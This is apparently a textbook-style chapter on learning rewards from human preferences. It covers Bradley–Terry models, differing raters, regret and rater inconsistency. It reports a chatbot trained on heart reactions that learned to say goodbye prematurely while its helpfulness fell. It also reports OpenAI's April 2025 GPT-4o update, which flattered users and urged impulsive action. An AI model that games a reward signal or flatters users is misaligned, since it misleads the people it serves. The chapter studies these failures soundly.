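A second test avoids this problem by holding the prompts fixed. Han and colleagues scored responses from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on the classifier's score.

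#### Training for reactions

They then used the score as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The three versions they tested on users, each with at least a million prompts, differed only in the weight on the Love reward:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
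| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

In the aggressive version, the helpfulness score fell by 0.25, or 16%. The percentage is hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would turn the same fall into 2%. The difference of 0.25 is meaningful because at that gap the model predicts that raters would choose the baseline's response 56% of the time. This is still a reward model's prediction, not a measure of what users found helpful.

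The aggressive version also said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish or just "ok". In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people often leave one when ending a pleasant conversation. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

#### Faults of the threshold and faults of the signal

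Some faults, such as a misplaced reference point or gaps distorted by silence or by users' differing strictness, would disappear if a reward model predicted every user's reactions perfectly. These are faults of the threshold model, and better statistics can reduce them.

Other faults would remain because the reactions themselves are a poor guide. Han and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering such examples out of the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. The classifier was also poor at telling true responses from false ones. Users gave hearts to claims they thought were correct, so even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward convincing mistakes.

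The cause of the premature goodbyes is harder to identify. If people give hearts to farewells only when they are already leaving, a perfect predictor of hearts would not reward a premature one. In that case, the classifier has learned to associate farewells with hearts without accounting for whether the user was leaving, and neither the threshold nor the signal is at fault. But if some users like a warm farewell in mid-conversation, the signal is at fault.

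### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

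This account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company published no test of the update without the new reward.

To the extent that the thumbs data were responsible, the signal itself was at fault. Users who click thumbs-up on flattery accurately report that it passed their threshold at that moment, so estimating the threshold more precisely would only have predicted those clicks better.

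The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, but users' liking for flattery could explain them. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

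## When people's choices do not fit the model

The models so far assume that all raters share one set of utilities, that every pair is equally hard to judge, and that judgments reflect stable preferences. Developers often also assume that a sequence of actions is worth the sum of its rewards, and that comparisons contain enough information to choose the best chatbot. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some failures matter much more than others.

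### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters want honest criticism of their short stories and 40% want encouragement. They compare a frank reply, a gentle one and a flattering one, and they never make mistakes.

| | Frank | Gentle | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 60% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
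| Pooled Bradley–Terry score | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.93 |

The frank reply has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the gentle reply first.

This happens because the fitted model reproduces each option's total wins. If raters compare every pair equally often, the option with more wins gets the higher score. The gentle reply wins 40% of the time against the frank one and always beats the flattering one, for an average of 70%. This average is the *Borda count*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count whenever the model is free to give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and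 colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Zermelo.

An option's Borda count depends on which other options it is compared with. Without the flattering reply, which nobody ranks first, the frank reply would lead with 60%. Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If those who like frankness pretended to prefer flattery to gentleness, the gentle reply's average would fall to 40% and the frank one would win. The frank reply would also come first if developers kept only the majority's choice from each pair, which is common practice according to Halpern and colleagues.

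Borda counts favour answers that most people find tolerable, which may be what a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But Borda counts can give too little weight to people with a lot at stake. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant by 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% prefer an answer that does by 10 units. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units. With logistic noise, however, the answer that doesn't mention it wins 58.5% of comparisons, and a pooled model scores that answer 0.34 higher.

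The win rate would also be 58.5% if every user preferred the answer without the grant by 0.34 units. Unlimited comparisons from anonymous users can't distinguish these two populations, so no fitting method can always find the answer with the higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this for any population with at least two types of user, as long as choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. The fitted order is correct in a special case that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify, where people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for each.

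Halpern and colleagues report how far the option Bradley–Terry ranks first can fall below the best option in average utility in the worst case. They assume that raters' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the log odds of choosing one option over another are η times the utility gap. When η is large, the best option's average utility can be at least about η times that of the option ranked first. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Training a chatbot to win comparisons directly, without fitting a score, achieves that limit.

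Recording who made each judgment helps more. If each user judged the two Pell Grant answers twice, a user's two verdicts would agree 68.5% of the time in the mixed population and 51.4% in the uniform one. Developers can also fit separate utilities. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe, which learns a few scoring functions shared by all raters and weights them differently for each rater, so a new rater needs to supply only a few comparisons. *MiCRo* (2025) mixes several Bradley–Terry models in proportions that depend on the prompt. A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone must still decide how much weight to give each group.

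Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a distribution of utilities, described in one version by a mean and a variance, as in Thurstone's law with r = 0. They trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no label showing which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, this method penalizes every divisive answer, including the frank reply.

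Accept models also go wrong when tastes differ. Suppose every user of the admissions chatbot has a threshold of 0.5 and gets a utility of 0 from the answer they like less. Users then accept the answer without the grant 57.3% of the time and the answer with it 50.2% of the time. But an answer's acceptance rate doesn't depend on which other answers are in the data unless users' thresholds shift.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

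In 1969 Tversky and Russo had prison inmates in Michigan judge which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. Participants chose the larger one 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape. No model in which the win rate depends only on the utility gap can fit both rates, because the gap was the same in both comparisons.

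He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, analyse a model that can. It divides the gap by a distance between the options,

p_ij = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i, j)),

where F is an increasing link function. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, so going from i to k directly is never longer than going through j. Thurstone's full law is a special case, in which d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions. If d is the same for every pair, the model reduces to an ordinary comparison model such as Bradley–Terry. With a logistic link, the rectangles with different shapes are about 2.4 times as far apart as those with similar shapes.

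He and Natenzon prove that choices fit this model if and only if they satisfy one condition. If i beats j and j beats k more than half the time, then i must beat k more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. For rates of 60% and 80%, i must beat k more than 60% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry requires more than 80%. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%. These choices satisfy He and Natenzon's condition but not Bradley–Terry's. Choices between lotteries show the same pattern.

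The triangle inequality also preserves some information about utility gaps. If every pair could have its own noise level, utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit the earlier win rates of 69%, 77% and 88%. With a logistic link, those utilities imply distances of 11.2 from A to B, 0.8 from B to C and 5.0 from A to C. The route from A to B through C would then be shorter than the direct one, which the moderate utility model doesn't allow. The model requires B's lead over C to be between 0.56 and 5.4 times A's lead over B. Bradley–Terry gives a single value, 1.51, so allowing for hard comparisons loses much, but not all, of the information about utility gaps.

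To narrow this range, an analyst needs an independent way to tell which options are similar. For the frogs and the lotteries, the distances implied by the choices had the same order as distances calculated from measurable attributes. A developer could let d depend on how much two answers differ in content, but would have to test whether this difference predicts how hard raters find the answers to compare.

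The model can still fail when raters disagree. If three equal groups of raters rank three answers i > j > k, j > k > i and k > i > j, then i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, each by two to one. No choice of utilities and distances in the model can reproduce this cycle.

An accept judgment avoids this problem because it involves no second option, but some answers can still be harder to judge than others. With normal noise of standard deviation s, a rater accepts an answer one unit above her threshold 84% of the time if s is 1. If s is 4, she accepts an answer two units above it only 69% of the time.

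### Judging by regret

When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots, they assumed that a clip's utility was the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. For example, a robot five steps from its goal might lose 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often.

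Let V be the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards. If chance plays no part, a clip's *regret* is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

Here V(start) is −5. The robot that moves towards the goal ends at V = −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends at V = −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose between clips by regret with logistic noise, they prefer the first clip σ(4) = 98% of the time. When chance plays a part, regret depends on expected results, so buying a bad lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

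Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. An optimal clip has zero regret and any other clip has more, so the clips that people like best show which actions are optimal. The result holds even when people's choices contain no noise.

Comparisons made by total reward can fail to identify optimal behaviour. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but the robot now gains 1 point per step, so its best strategy is never to reach the goal. If people judge by regret while the developer assumes they judge by total reward, the model learns minus an action's regret as its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines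 this confusion.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants then compared pairs of short drives, and the final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out choices somewhat better than the total reward model. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when data were scarce, but with more data both models produced near-optimal driving.

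Participants had learned the rules and could see the whole map, which made good driving easier to recognize. *SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model wrongly assumes evaluators can estimate how good each action is, and proposes a model between the two. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead changes people's training and the interface so that their judgments fit the developer's chosen model.

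Comparing two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt by regret is the same as comparing them by total reward, because both start from the same point and no further reward follows either one. The choice between regret and total reward could matter when raters judge unfinished work, such as part of a chain of reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes this case.

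Regret would affect accept judgments even of complete answers, because V(start) doesn't cancel when a rater judges a single answer. A rater who accepts answers with low regret demands more when a better answer is possible, so her reward threshold differs from prompt to prompt.

### Scores that change with the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether people always have a stable preference to estimate. Besides reporting the conflicting scores for a greeting described earlier, they searched two datasets with 100-point scales for people who had scored similar items differently. They identified similar items with software that measures similarity of meaning, and called a person's two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

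In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs of scores were inconsistent (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (35.7%). But in four of the seven pairs of prompts behind the PluriHarms figure, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

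Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency does not average out over many raters as ordinary noise would, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent whether or not her views are firmer. The study leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

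Ghafouri and colleagues think different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. A developer should discard scores that reflect no preference, reword questions that people misread, and keep preferences that are real but weak. They accept that standard methods can be extended to give each rater a separate noise level, but the extra parameters won't distinguish these cases. Repeating a small set of items, some with new wording, would help distinguish them and costs little. Screening raters by background would not help, since demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

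This evidence is most relevant to accept models, because the raters scored items one at a time and calling an item "harmful" depends on a cut-off. In a comparison, a shift in how strictly someone uses the scale would cancel out, but sensitivity to wording might not, since one answer may be phrased more appealingly than the other.

### Whether comparisons are enough

Even perfectly stable raters may not supply the information a developer needs. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always select the best available chatbot. In their proof, two chatbots differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different chatbots. Their comparison data are identical, so any method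 must select the same chatbot for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

The proof assumes that raters never make mistakes, so it does not contradict the earlier argument that inconsistent choices reveal distances. The developer who cares more about a prompt has a larger utility gap on it. If the noise has a known and constant size, a larger gap means the better answer wins more often, so the two datasets differ and the proof no longer applies.

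Whitfill and Slocum also dispute that the noise is constant. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The win rates are about the same, but the second difference matters far more. In the moderate utility model, a gap of 0.1 at a distance of 0.02 and a gap of 10 at a distance of 2 both give a ratio of 5, and so a win rate of 99.3%. The noise in people's choices shows how large a gap is relative to the difficulty of the comparison, which can differ greatly from how much the gap matters.

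Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, who reported spending 6–10% longer on each than on a plain comparison. The payments were hypothetical. To put the labelers on a common scale, they suggest dividing each labeler's figures by the standard deviation of those figures, which treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall.

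Two of their arguments against Bradley–Terry are weak. They observe that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model only requires the noise in a judgment to be logistic, not the gaps across different pairs. They also report that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO. A model trained to predict amounts has an obvious advantage in that test, especially since DPO's scores are in a different unit.

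The training results are more persuasive. In one experiment, labelers said which of two chatbots, differing on only three prompts, they preferred overall. Training on willingness to pay favoured the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each answer by the stated payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, so the new method did better mainly where labelers thought the difference was important. In a simulation the benefit was larger, at 50% more reward than DPO, but DPO was given error-free labels, which removed the inconsistency that could have revealed distances.

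Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data have the same limitation, since a user may reject an answer for a typo or for dangerous advice. Researchers could measure importance with accept judgments by asking users whether an improvement is worth a stated price, and varying that price.

### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Developers will go on fitting Bradley–Terry models to data that violate these assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model to the true win rates. More exactly, it minimizes

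Σ w_ij KL(p_ij, σ(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i is the score of answer i, p_ij is the true win rate, w_ij is the share of comparisons spent on that pair, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities.

The weights matter because a wrong model can't fit every pair. In the short-story example, the gentle reply scores 0.31 higher than the frank one when every pair is compared equally often. If the raters' preferences stay the same but 80% of the comparisons are between those two replies, with the rest split evenly between the other pairs, the frank reply scores 0.29 higher. A classifier trained on accept judgments also finds the closest fit, with each answer weighted by how often people judge it.

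A restricted reward model adds errors of its own. Suppose four answers have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all raters rank them 4, 3, 1, 2 from best to worst. If the model's score is just length multiplied by a weight, the best fit gives longer answers higher scores. It therefore ranks the answer of length 2 above the answer of length 1, although every rater prefers the answer of length 1. Halpern and colleagues describe a general theorem of this kind for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

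Conversely, data can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly without anyone having judged quality. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the chosen answer to each prompt comes from one source and the rejected answer comes independently from another. An answer's learned score is the logarithm of the first source's probability of writing it divided by the second's. If a developer labels a strong chatbot's answers "chosen" and a weak one's "rejected", an answer that the strong chatbot writes three times as often as the weak one scores log 3, or 1.10, whether or not it is good.

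When the data do fit the model, two properties determine how easy it is to learn the right order. The *margin* is the true gap between two scores. The order is right if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin. *Connectivity* measures how well the compared pairs distinguish one possible scoring function from another. It is zero if no comparisons link two groups of answers and the model can shift each group's scores independently. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

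Simulations with 16 items tested both properties. Spacing the true scores evenly, while keeping their order, improved accuracy when comparisons were scarce because it widened the smallest margins, but it also erased the original distances between the scores. Choosing rejected items that were nearly all very bad, or nearly all very good, reduced connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing rejected items to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.
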